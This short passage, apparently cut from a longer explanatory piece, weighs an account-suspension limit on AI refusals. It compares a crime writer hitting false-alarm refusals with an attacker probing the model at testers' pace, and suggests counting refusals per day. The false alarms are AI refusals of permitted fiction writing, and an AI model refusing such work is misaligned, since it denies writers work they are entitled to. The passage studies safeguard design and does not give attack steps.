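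A limit on refusals could also hurt crime writers. A heavy user who got one false alarm every two days would reach 20 refusals in 40 days, while an attacker working at the testers' pace would reach 20 in about three and a half hours. The company could spare most of those writers by counting only the refusals within a single day, though a writer whose false alarms all came in one long scene might still lose their account.
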